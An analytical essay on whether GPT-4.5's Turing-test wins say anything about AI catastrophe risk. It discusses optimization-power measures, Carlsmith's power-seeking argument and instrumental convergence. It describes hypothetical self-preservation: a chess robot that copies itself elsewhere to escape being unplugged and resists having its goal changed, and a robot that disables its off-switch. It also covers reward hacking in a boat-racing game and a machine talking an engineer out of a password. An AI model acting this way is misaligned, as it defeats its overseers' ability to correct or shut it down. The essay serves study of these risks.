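The best-known modern version of these arguments comes from the linguist Emily Bender, who in a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller describes two people stranded on separate islands who send messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander, and the small talk goes well. Then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon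 out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything in the world.

Bender and Koller argue that no system can learn meaning from the form of language alone. In their account, the octopus fails with the bear because it doesn't know what the words refer to, and they don't discuss whether it is conscious. Unlike Block's and Searle's arguments, theirs implies that the system will *behave* differently from a person once the conversation moves to something new and practical.

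The octopus overheard only two people, while a language model's training text includes many descriptions of bears, sticks and people in danger. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about the bear without ever having met one. Bender and Koller could still say that a chatbot doesn't know what a bear is. But in that case, not knowing this, in their sense, doesn't prevent a system from giving useful help, and probably wouldn't prevent harmful help either.

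The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by probabilities, and the phrase describes a language model as stringing together bits of language according to how they usually combine, without reference to what they mean. Quillette's *Terminators and Parrots* (2025) takes this to mean that models do little more than return their training data, and objects that they make complex inferences, such as when they recognise abnormalities in medical scans. The size of Block's table also counts against that version, since most conversations contain messages that aren't in any training data. Neither objection refutes the milder version, that models combine familiar pieces in new ways without understanding them. But the milder version doesn't specify how good the combinations can be, and a new combination of familiar steps might be a good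 plan.

Quillette treats planning as separate from consciousness, and says that models are goal-directed but cannot plan across a wide range of subjects. If true, this would be much more reassuring than any comparison to parrots. But it is a claim about performance, and it now looks outdated. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe systems that reason, act, observe the results and adapt without a person guiding each step.

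### What prediction rewards

The best reply to the skeptics starts with how a language model acquires its general procedure, which is by being trained to predict what people write. What people write depends on what they believe and want, so a model that can work out an author's beliefs and aims should predict better than one that can't.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, sets this out as a simple account of where text comes from. Each author has some beliefs B and desires D, drawn from a population of possible authors:

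(B, D) ~ p_agent

An author forms an intention to communicate something that fits their beliefs and desires, and chooses words to do so. Someone who sees only the words can reason backwards to the author's intention, beliefs and desires. According to Andreas, a language model begins with no commitment to any particular beliefs, but the text so far narrows down what a hypothetical author could believe, want and intend.

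An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose a model is reading an advertisement for a used car, and one seller in five is in a hurry. Hurried sellers describe the price as negotiable 60% of the time and other sellers 10% of the time, so the word "negotiable" starts with a probability of 20%. Then the advertisement says that the car has to go by Friday, which half of hurried sellers write but only 5% of the others. The probability that this seller is in a hurry rises from 20% to 71%, so by keeping track of what the seller wants, the model can raise the probability of "negotiable" from 20% to 46%.

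A model could also get the same result without representing a seller at all, just by learning that "Friday" and "negotiable" often occur together. The two methods would give different results for an unusual advertisement, such as one explaining that the landlord is clearing out the garage on the ninth. A model that represents what sellers want should still predict a lower price, while one that relies on the word "Friday" would have no basis for doing so. Since models constantly process text that wasn't in their training data, training should favour the more general method. How far it does so is an empirical question, and a real model may use a mix of both.

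The AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that some text is much harder to predict than to write. Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their prime factors. Whoever wrote the entry "8633, 89, 97" only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model that has read as far as "8633" has to find the factors. Anyone can make up a nonsense word, but giving the right one a 20% probability in advance would take extraordinary knowledge of the speaker. So learning to predict human text doesn't have to stop at human ability, because a model can always gain by predicting better.

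Yudkowsky also compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess their mistakes. She can act out those mistakes on stage without being prone to them herself. This fits the San Diego games, where a witness could seem more human by not knowing something. A model that convincingly plays a vague, slangy student may not be vague itself.

This argument shows only what training rewards, which may be quite different from what a model has learned. Yudkowsky accepts that the models won't be able to factor large numbers, and one commenter complains that the title is about what the models are while the argument is only about their training task. The argument also covers only part of how a current model was made because, as the same commenter notes, developers now use many kinds of training besides predicting human text.

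The other limit is that a Turing test requires only realistic text. Yudkowsky says that predicting a particular text is generally harder than generating a realistic one. A witness who is asked where she grew up can name any town, because the judge won't compare her answer with a real person's exact words. The evidence that a model represents people's beliefs and aims therefore comes mostly from its training. That evidence would be about as strong if the model had never taken the test, and it applies equally to GPT-4.5 with or without its persona prompt.

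### A character's goal and a model's goal

Even if a model represents what people want, it might not want anything itself. A crime novelist has to know what the poisoner wants and what she would do if the cook came back early, but the novelist's own aim is to finish the book.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) similarly treats a chatbot as playing a role, which lets us talk about the beliefs and goals of its character without assuming that the underlying system is like a person. In the paper's account, the chatbot is more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor with a script, because it doesn't commit to one role in advance. It generates a distribution of characters, which narrows as the conversation continues to those consistent with what has been said so far. The paper draws on the writer Janus's (2022) idea of the model as a simulator that can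 produce endlessly many characters, or *simulacra*.

If the instructions for the student in the San Diego games don't mention a family and nobody has asked about one, nothing settles whether she has a sister. When a judge asks, the model gives some probability to "yeah, one sister" and some to "nah, only child", and the software picks one. That choice rules out the characters who don't fit it. If the experimenters replayed the game from the same point, the software might pick the other answer. For the human witness, the answer was settled before the game began.

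The same could happen with a goal. If asked why she chose psychology, the character might say she wants to become a therapist, but in a replay she might say she just liked the lecturer. Her ambition would depend on which word the software picked, and it would end when the chat ended, so it gives very little reason to expect the system to work towards anything.

*Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that characters also tend to become inconsistent in long dialogues, when the scenario changes, and in simulated decisions. It concludes that instructions about linguistic style are not enough to keep them consistent. A judge in a chat could miss this problem, because they mainly see the style and rarely see the character make a decision that matters. But the survey also describes newer systems as moving from performance to behaviour driven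 by motives, so some developers are trying to make characters act on their goals more consistently.

The distinction between playing a character with a goal and having that goal stops mattering when the character's choices are good enough to work and something carries them out. A program that predicts a strong chess player's moves and plays them is a strong opponent. Someone who loses their savings to a chatbot playing a swindler is no better off because the chatbot was only playing a role. An *agent scaffold* (which van Duijn and colleagues call a harness) is software that runs a model in a loop with tools and memory and turns its text into actions, so it can carry out a character's steps towards a goal.

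Whether a goal belongs to a character or to the model itself still matters for predicting what the system will do in other situations. If the goal belongs only to a character, it should disappear when the developers change the instructions. If training gave the model its own goal, that goal should show up across many characters, even when nobody has asked for it. A character's goal is easier to correct, but it isn't harmless, since a scaffold could keep the same character going for weeks. Researchers can try to tell the two apart by changing the instructions and comparing what the system does, but they can't make that comparison from one conversation with one character.

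### Talking and planning as separate abilities

There are real examples of every combination of conversation and planning:

| | Plans | Does not plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Converses** | A person arranging a journey by telephone | ELIZA |
| **Does not converse** | Chess and Go engines | A thermostat |

Turing probably wouldn't have been surprised that chess engines can plan even though they can't converse. He wrote one of the first designs for a chess program, and McDermott thinks he would surely have accepted that a program could act intelligently without being able to speak.

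ELIZA is a less convincing example of the opposite case, because it shows only that a system can hold a poor conversation without planning. Block's table would hold an excellent one, but nobody can build it. The persona-prompted GPT-4.5 converses well, but it can't replace ELIZA as the example because researchers have found some signs of planning inside language models. Any system that can talk very well about everything might have to learn some planning.

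Even so, being able to plan when a conversation calls for it is different from using that ability to pursue a goal. We know from long experience how often people who talk sensibly about a plan go on to carry it out. We have much less experience of this with language models, and their training on human descriptions of plans could make them good at discussing plans whether or not they would carry them out.

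## How AI-risk theorists defined the dangerous quantity

Long before any chatbot could hold a good conversation, AI-risk theorists defined the dangerous quantity as how successfully a system steers events towards outcomes it ranks highly, whether or not it talks, thinks or feels like a person. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) still used the name "Artificial Intelligence" for such a machine, but said that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

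### Knowing the destination but not the route

In a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2006) defines an optimization process as a system that hits small targets in large search spaces and so has coherent effects on the world. His example is a friend driving a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he can predict that they will end up at the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and had to make completely different turns.

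Natural selection also fits the definition. It has produced wings and eyes, which a random shuffling of molecules would almost never produce, yet it has no mind. The definition therefore doesn't require the ability to converse.

The airport example also suggests looking for optimization by changing the starting point and seeing whether the destination stays the same. The San Diego experimenters did something similar when they ran GPT-4.5 without its persona, and its win rate was about 36% instead of 73%. GPT-4.5 usually won only with a persona that somebody else had written, so its wins are weak evidence of optimization, like the arrivals of a driver who usually needs written directions to reach the airport.

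### Counting the outcomes

Yudkowsky turned the idea into a number in *Optimization* (2008), and went through the complications a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). To calculate it, list the possible outcomes and rank them by the system's own preferences. Then count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieved, divide by the total number, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

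optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / all possible outcomes)

Suppose the journey to the wedding in Lisbon involves ten choices between two connections, giving 1,024 possible routes, and the sister who sets out wants to arrive as early as possible. If she finds the fastest route, only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, so she scores 10 bits. The fourth-fastest route would score 8 bits, a route halfway down the ranking 1 bit, and the slowest route 0 bits. Each extra bit halves the size of the target, so 20 bits is enough to hit a target of about one in a million outcomes.

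Some outcomes are much more likely than others even if the system does nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces the count with the probability that an outcome at least this good would have occurred if the system had not acted. The two versions agree when all outcomes are equally likely without the system's action.

Both versions need to know what the system prefers. The sister who stayed at home did badly if she wanted to be at the wedding, but very well if she mostly wanted to keep dry. And after thirty coin flips, anyone can claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore requires a supposed preference to help predict what happens next, by more than enough to make up for the extra assumption. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. But a person playing against the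 chess computer Deep Blue can predict that it will win much more easily than they can predict its moves, so describing it as trying to win is useful.

According to *Optimization*, the idea of a powerful optimization process is both necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If a machine's actions wipe out humanity, "you are still dead", even if someone insists that the machine is mechanical and not really intelligent. An AI with very little ability to steer the future can't do much harm or good.

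The second half of this claim needs a qualification, as one of Yudkowsky's own examples shows. *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting the switch counts as one bit of optimization, so a very weak system could destroy the world if somebody connected it to that switch. The claim is more convincing for a system that has to find its own way to cause a disaster while people try to stop it.

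### What a conversation scores

The score in the imitation game depends only on whether the judge picks the machine as the human. If the machine ranks winning above losing, a win counts as 1 bit because it is the better of two outcomes, and a loss counts as 0. GPT-4.5 with its persona averaged 0.73 bits a game, and ELIZA averaged 0.23. A machine whose result depended on a coin toss would average 0.5 bits, so even these small numbers may overstate the machine's contribution.

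The score also depends on the default. If by default ELIZA plays the machine and wins 23% of its games, a win scores 2.1 bits instead of 1.

Scoring the text instead of the verdict gives a very different number. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^40 possible strings of 40 characters, or about 2^190. On Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, about 2^40 of them are plausible English. If the ranking puts all the plausible strings above all the gibberish, the share of outcomes at least as good as a plausible message is 2^40 / 2^190, or 2^−150. One short, sensible message therefore scores about 150 bits.

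ELIZA's reply "Your boyfriend made you come here" gets a similar score. Its 33 characters come to about 124 bits on the same calculation, although ELIZA produced it by swapping two words in the user's sentence and dropping a third.

| What counts as a possible outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge's choice between two witnesses | 1 bit for a win |
| 40-character strings of letters and spaces | about 150 bits |
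| 40-character strings from a keyboard with 95 characters | about 220 bits |
| Plausible English messages of 40 characters | 0 bits |

These scores are all correct, but they have little to do with extinction. A score of 150 bits means that a monkey at a typewriter would be extraordinarily unlikely to do as well. The outcomes that matter for extinction are states of the world, such as who controls the power stations and whether anyone is alive. A sentence that scores 150 bits as a string of characters may have no effect on the world beyond making a psychology student click on the left side of the screen. The one-bit switch shows that an action with a low score can have enormous consequences.

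You can't use the formula to identify a dangerous system until somebody has specified the outcomes, the ranking and the default. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate it exactly outside small, formal problems, and treats it as an ideal for other methods to approximate. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that choosing the default is basically the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but to assign the right probabilities, you already have to know what makes some tasks harder than others. This objection seems correct, and it makes the formula more useful for describing the danger than for measuring it.

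### Three objections

A commenter called Toby asked readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* to compare two tasks. The first is to print 10 million bits with no two neighbouring bits the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. The second is to print 10 million bits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so the song scores lower. Yet composing a song seems to need much more intelligence than alternating bits, which takes only a few lines of code.

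Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people think of the short program immediately and don't notice any effort. Someone who could only submit random strings to a sealed box and learn whether each was right would find alternating bits the harder task. On this view, how impressive a solution seems to humans is a more complicated notion that has to be built from the simpler one. The reply saves the formula from contradiction, but it also means that the number of bits doesn't show how hard a task is for any particular solver. Random typing would hardly ever produce an English sentence, for example, but a trained language model does so easily.

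Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, to power an endless search for any sign that the coin has survived. The coin had about an even chance of not landing heads anyway, so all this activity scores slightly less than 1 bit.

*Optimization* suggests an answer, because it also describes a way to score plans. If the system's preferences have numerical values, you can calculate what share of all possible plans have an expected value at least as high as the chosen plan's. Suppose the AI attaches some value to raising its certainty about the coin from 99.99% to 99.999%. Hardly any plans would do as well as the one with the Dyson sphere, so that plan scores many bits. This repair seems reasonable, though it requires knowing how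 much the AI values each outcome as well as how it ranks them.

The coin example is closest to the worry about extinction, because the AI's goal has nothing to do with people and the danger comes from the resources it takes to achieve that goal. The thesis that many different goals lead to steps like this is called instrumental convergence. Measuring only whether the AI achieved its goal would miss this danger.

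The remaining objection is that the formula leaves out the resources used in searching. A commenter called Tim pointed out that if the number of attempts doesn't matter, the best method is usually to try everything. *Optimization* divides optimization power by the resources used, and reserves the word "intelligence" for the result. One participant in the 2012 discussion *How to measure optimisation power* answers that the formula already includes these resources implicitly. A burglar who tries every combination of a safe will not open it before the owner comes home, so the slow method scores low in any realistic setting.

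Total steering power is the better measure of danger, because someone harmed by an AI has no reason to care whether it was efficient. Efficiency still matters for forecasting, because a system that needs a trillion attempts to open a safe may be too expensive to run.

People also use the number of bits as evidence that an optimizer exists. *Measuring Optimization Power* says that highly optimized events are strong evidence of one. A commenter replied that this depends on what an optimizer would have done. If any optimizer in the situation would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one, even though it had only a one-in-1,024 chance of occurring by luck.

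### Universal intelligence

Instead of relying on one set of outcomes that somebody has picked, a measure could average over nearly all possible tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried this. They compared definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, and its universal intelligence is

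Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, described by how likely it is to take each possible action after any given history.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that follow computable probabilities and never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
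- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits gets about one in a million, so simple environments count for most.

One of their environments is a playground slide. An agent that rests at the bottom on move *k* gets a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing earns nothing, but the agent slides down on the next move, and sliding on move *k* earns 2^(−k). An agent that considers only its next reward never climbs, and its rewards add up to 1/16. One that looks two moves ahead climbs and slides repeatedly, for a total of 1/3. Planning therefore raises the score, although the formula has no term for planning or anything else inside the agent.

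Deep Blue plays chess superbly but has very low universal intelligence, because it can do nothing else and chess is a single environment with a small weight. The imitation game could likewise be treated as an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the judge picks the machine, but a program that simulates a human judge would presumably be very long. If the shortest one had a million bits, a machine that won every time would add only 2^(−1,000,000) to its score. The skills that win the game might also help in other environments, but the machine would have to show that by performing well in them.

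Legg and Hutter report a common criticism of the Turing test, that it tests "humanness rather than intelligence", since a machine has to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic. They also recount that a judge once mistook a person for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

They are similarly unconcerned about Block's table and Searle's Chinese room. If an agent succeeds in a huge range of environments, they don't mind whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table. Understanding matters to them only if it changes the agent's performance, in which case the score already reflects it. But they disagree with Yudkowsky about efficiency. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller.

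No computer can calculate K exactly, so nobody can work out a real system's score under the formula. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition and leave a practical test to later work.

### Agents and superoptimizers

Mainstream AI research had already moved away from human likeness. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, writes that some early researchers wanted to emulate human thinking, but the field settled on rationality, which judges a machine's intelligence by how well its actions can be expected to serve its objectives. He defines an agent as "an entity that perceives and acts". This covers people, companies, thermostats and also chatbots, since they receive text and send text back. Calling a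 chatbot an agent in Russell's sense therefore doesn't imply that it has much agency in the graded sense.

Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever other people want or do. The catastrophe he describes requires a highly competent machine and people who can't specify completely and correctly what they want, but the machine doesn't have to become conscious and invent its own objectives.

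In Russell's account, people give the machine a fixed objective. This describes a route planner or a chess program better than a chat model, since nobody writes down what a chat model should achieve in the world. Russell's argument still applies if the model acquires such an objective in training or is given one by a user, but we can't tell whether either has happened from the fact that the model sounds human in conversation.

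Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, wanted to drop the word "intelligence". They cite studies in which people associate intelligence with being verbally skilled, socially competent, careful and not dishonest. People feel positively about intelligence, so they readily assume that an intelligent machine would have other good qualities. A judge in a Turing test mostly sees verbal and social skill, and could easily credit a charming chatbot with care and honesty that it hasn't shown.

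Muehlhauser and Helm replace the term "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", a machine that is very capable of achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. A superoptimizer whose goal was to make paperclips would be extremely good at making them, but that skill is no reason to expect it to be honest or to decide at some point that it had made enough. A superoptimizer need not be sentient or have "understanding" in Searle's sense.

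Muehlhauser and Helm also think Legg's formula is too narrow, because it measures only how well an agent collects reward. An agent that cares only about reward might seize control of its own reward signal and lose interest in everything else. They have in mind a machine with goals about the state of the world, such as how many paperclips exist.

### Where conversation does count

AI-risk theorists have not always treated the Turing test as irrelevant. In 2013, MIRI published two posts on definitions. *What is Intelligence?* defines intelligence as optimization power divided by resources used, and explains that people usually care about a machine's performance rather than any particular internal feature. *What is AGI?* suggests four practical ways to recognise artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can solve problems across many different domains, and the first is a Turing test.

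The post lists the tests in what it calls their apparent order of difficulty:

| Test | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|
| Turing test, in a version based on the $100,000 Loebner Prize | Convince half the judges that it is human in 30 minutes of free conversation, while also interpreting sound and images |
| Coffee test | Go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee |
| Robot college student | Enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get a degree |
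| Employment test | Be able to automate economically important jobs completely |

The post favors the employment test, proposed by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson. Even so, a reader in 2013 could reasonably have concluded that a machine able to pass a demanding Turing test might have general intelligence, which MIRI understood as efficient optimization across domains. Someone who remembers that post has some excuse for finding a pass alarming.

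The excuse is limited because the San Diego games used only text and lasted at most 15 minutes, which falls short of the conditions MIRI described. The post also warns against relying too much on any such test. In 1958, three leading AI researchers wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Machines without general intelligence beat the best human players about 15 years before MIRI's post.

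In his risk chapter, Yudkowsky argues more firmly against judging machines by their likeness to people. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because human brains are so similar. In one experiment he describes, participants read stories about a computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. They pictured it in strongly humanlike terms, although participants in such studies say they know better. Yudkowsky writes that the space of possible AI designs is so large that two of them might be less alike than a person and a petunia. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), a blog post drawn from the same material, compares the word "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck.

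Humanlike conversation would then be poor evidence of humanlike motives. The chapter uses the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the mistake of assuming that a machine will do something because it can. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that is no reason to expect one unless it also wants to bake it. Someone who argues that a chatbot intends to deceive people because it could makes the same mistake. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom likewise writes that an AI's motives could be much less human than a space alien's.

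Yet both writers think social ability would help make such a machine powerful. Yudkowsky complains that the word "superintelligence" makes people imagine something bookish, good at chess and mathematics, when such a machine might also be superhumanly persuasive and far better than people at predicting and manipulating social situations. Bostrom includes social manipulation, along with hacking and technological research, among the six abilities he thinks would matter most strategically.

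A Turing test measures a small part of the ability to persuade people, but the judge loses nothing by being fooled. It is much harder to persuade an engineer to hand over a password when she has been trained to refuse and could lose her job. A machine might manage that without seeming human.

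## Which steps of the catastrophe argument a conversation can test

A machine that persuaded an engineer to reveal a password would not have done much harm yet. To cause a catastrophe on its own, it would also need a goal that the password helped it achieve, a plan for using the password, and the ability to carry out that plan while people tried to stop it. Writers on AI risk have set out these requirements as separate premises, and a conversation provides much more evidence about some of them than about others.

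### The argument in six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into six claims about the years up to 2070:

1. Developers will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
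4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways with very large effects, such as more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, which means that it will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

*Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some of the tasks that bring great power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. A system has *agentic planning* if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has *strategic awareness* if that model is reasonably accurate about the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

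The catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument is a little broader than extinction, since people could survive without any control over their future. He contrasts a capable power-seeking system with a nuclear meltdown. Contamination from a meltdown spreads and is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system would work out how to defeat the people trying to contain it.

The probability of each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities multiply. Carlsmith put the product at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. For illustration, six premises at 61% each would also give about 5%. Proving the first one would raise the product only to about 8%, because the other five would be as uncertain as before.

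### A robot that only plays chess

Premises 3 and 4 rest largely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals give a system reason to seek the same means. In a 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained the idea with a chess-playing robot. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and whatever kind of program it uses. A robot that is switched off cannot play chess, so a sufficiently capable one would act to stay on.

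A robot can have a reason to avoid being shut down without having an instinct for survival, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose its goal is for as many good games of chess as possible to be played. It plays 20 a day, and an engineer will unplug it for good tonight. If it does nothing, there will be no more games. If it spends an hour sending a copy of itself to another computer, it will play about one game fewer today, but the copy will have a 10% chance of running for a year. A year of chess is 7,300 games, so sending the copy gives up about one game and adds 730 on average. A robot that chooses the action with the highest expected number of games will send the copy.

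The same calculation favours taking over more computers, which would let the robot play more games. It also favours stopping the engineer from changing the robot's goal to draughts, because the robot would then play less chess. Omohundro expects such systems to try to improve their own programs too, and to treat any barrier to this as another problem to solve. In *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

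An ordinary chess engine does none of this, however well it plays. Its model of the world covers only the 64 squares of the board, so it doesn't include the power cable. Omohundro's robot needs a model that includes itself, the engineer and the plug, which is part of what Carlsmith means by strategic awareness. It also needs to be able to do more than move pieces.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the example into a general thesis. Some means would raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many situations, and Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Besides survival and resources, his list includes keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and developing better technology. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could always calculate more of them with more computers.

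Giving a system a modest goal may not avoid the problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* recounts Russell's example of a robot that disables its own off-switch so that nothing can stop it from fetching a cup of coffee. That robot would seem to have no further reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, but Bostrom describes a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips and then goes on acquiring resources to check that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, so the system would stop if its goals penalized using resources, and designers would have to make sure that they did.

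Bostrom also allows for exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little reason to become cleverer, and an agent that arrives late may find that its rivals have already taken all the resources.

### What a passed test shows about each premise

The judges in San Diego compared the machines with students and paid volunteers, whereas Carlsmith's standard for advanced capability is outperforming the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power. Persuasion is one of those tasks, but a Turing test measures only a little of it. A system could also meet the standard without being able to pass the test. For example, a machine that outperformed every engineer and military strategist would qualify even if its stiff prose showed judges that it wasn't human.

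In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of the arguments for AI catastrophe, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) suggest the word "supercapability" instead of "superintelligence". They write that the argument from power-seeking doesn't assume a single general intelligence, or that AI systems will be conscious or have humanlike beliefs and desires.

Agentic planning requires a system to make plans and carry them out. Even an hour of questions from an expert would test only whether it can make them.

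Conversation is better suited to testing strategic awareness, because part of that awareness is knowledge that a system can put into words. Omohundro reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands why a chess robot should avoid being turned off. Anyone can ask a chatbot to explain this, and a good explanation shows that the model has the information. But this test works at least as well on a chatbot that doesn't try to pass for human.

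*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes a claim about situational awareness where Carlsmith's argument refers to strategic awareness. A system has situational awareness if it knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. In San Diego, the instructions told GPT-4.5 that it was about to take part in a Turing test, so its success doesn't show that it could have worked this out itself.

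Premise 2 concerns people's reasons for building such systems. A pass shows that a company could offer a convincing companion or customer-service agent, which gives it a reason to build systems that talk well. It provides little evidence of demand for systems that plan and act. Bales and colleagues report Carlsmith's view that systems with goals are useful for complex tasks, so developers may build them deliberately, or goals may emerge unintentionally in training. They also cite Eric Drexler, who argues that developers can and should build advanced AI without such goals.

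The evidence for premise 3 comes mainly from training experiments. Bales and colleagues describe a system that its designers rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. Because the reward was for points rather than for winning, the system steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Another system learned to collect virtual apples and pick up shields against monsters. It did well in training, but it kept picking up shields in new settings that had no monsters, where they were useless. Both systems are far simpler than those in Carlsmith's argument, so the experiments show how unintended goals can arise, but not how serious those goals would be.

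A passed Turing test indirectly makes premise 3 slightly more plausible. Carlsmith worries about systems that look attractive to deploy despite having dangerous goals. The persona prompt made GPT-4.5 much more convincing as a person without changing its weights, so an agreeable manner is easy to produce, and a developer can infer very little from it about what else a system would do. Developers therefore can't rely on a system's manner to find the dangerous ones. The effect is slight because they have other ways to find them.

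To test premise 4, researchers need to see what a system does when it has access to money, computers or people it could use. A Turing test gives it access only to the judge. A witness might boast about seizing power, but the boast could just be part of the role it is playing.

Premise 5 depends mostly on how well people and institutions contain a failure. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so cooperating AI systems could gain power through their numbers. Persuasive systems would also recruit human helpers more easily, so conversational skill matters a little to this premise. Premise 6 is a judgement about what makes the future valuable, so no test of a machine could settle it.

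| Premise | What would test it | What conversation adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced capability | Comparison with the best humans at research, engineering, strategy and persuasion | A little evidence about persuasion |
| 1. Agentic planning | Long tasks in which the system has to act and revise its plans | Evidence that it can describe a plan, if the judge asks for one |
| 1. Strategic awareness | Questions about power and shutdown, then checks on whether the system uses this knowledge | Good evidence of the knowledge, but not of its use |
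| 2. Incentives | What developers build and customers pay for | Evidence that convincing talk is available to sell |
| 3. Difficulty of avoiding power-seeking | Training experiments, followed by tests in unfamiliar situations | A warning that a pleasant manner is easy to produce |
| 4. Harmful power-seeking | Behaviour when the system has real opportunities | Almost nothing |
| 5. Disempowerment | How well people and institutions contain failures | A little, where persuasion would help |
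| 6. Catastrophe | Moral argument | Nothing |

### From useful to catastrophic

A system might have all three of Carlsmith's properties and still be harmless. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that supporters of the argument move too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

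Thorstad separates three claims. The weakest is that some means, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. The catastrophe argument needs a third, much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that these agents would be likely to pursue those means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that a system's goals are slightly wrong doesn't establish the third claim. A system that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned, but it wouldn't follow that it would sacrifice humanity to get people to drink more of it.

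Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define the power of a state *s* as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the total reward the agent can expect if it acts as well as possible from there on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. Power in this sense is how well the agent can do later, on average across those reward functions.

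In a simplified case of the theorem, an agent can shut down forever, or stay on and then settle permanently in one of two rooms. The three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 a turn, in an unknown order. Shutdown is worth 2 on average. The better of the two rooms is worth 3 in four of the six possible orders and 2 in the others, an average of about 2.67, so staying on gives the agent more power. Staying on is also the best choice in those four orders. With 99 rooms instead of two, one of the rooms would be the best outcome in 99% of orders.

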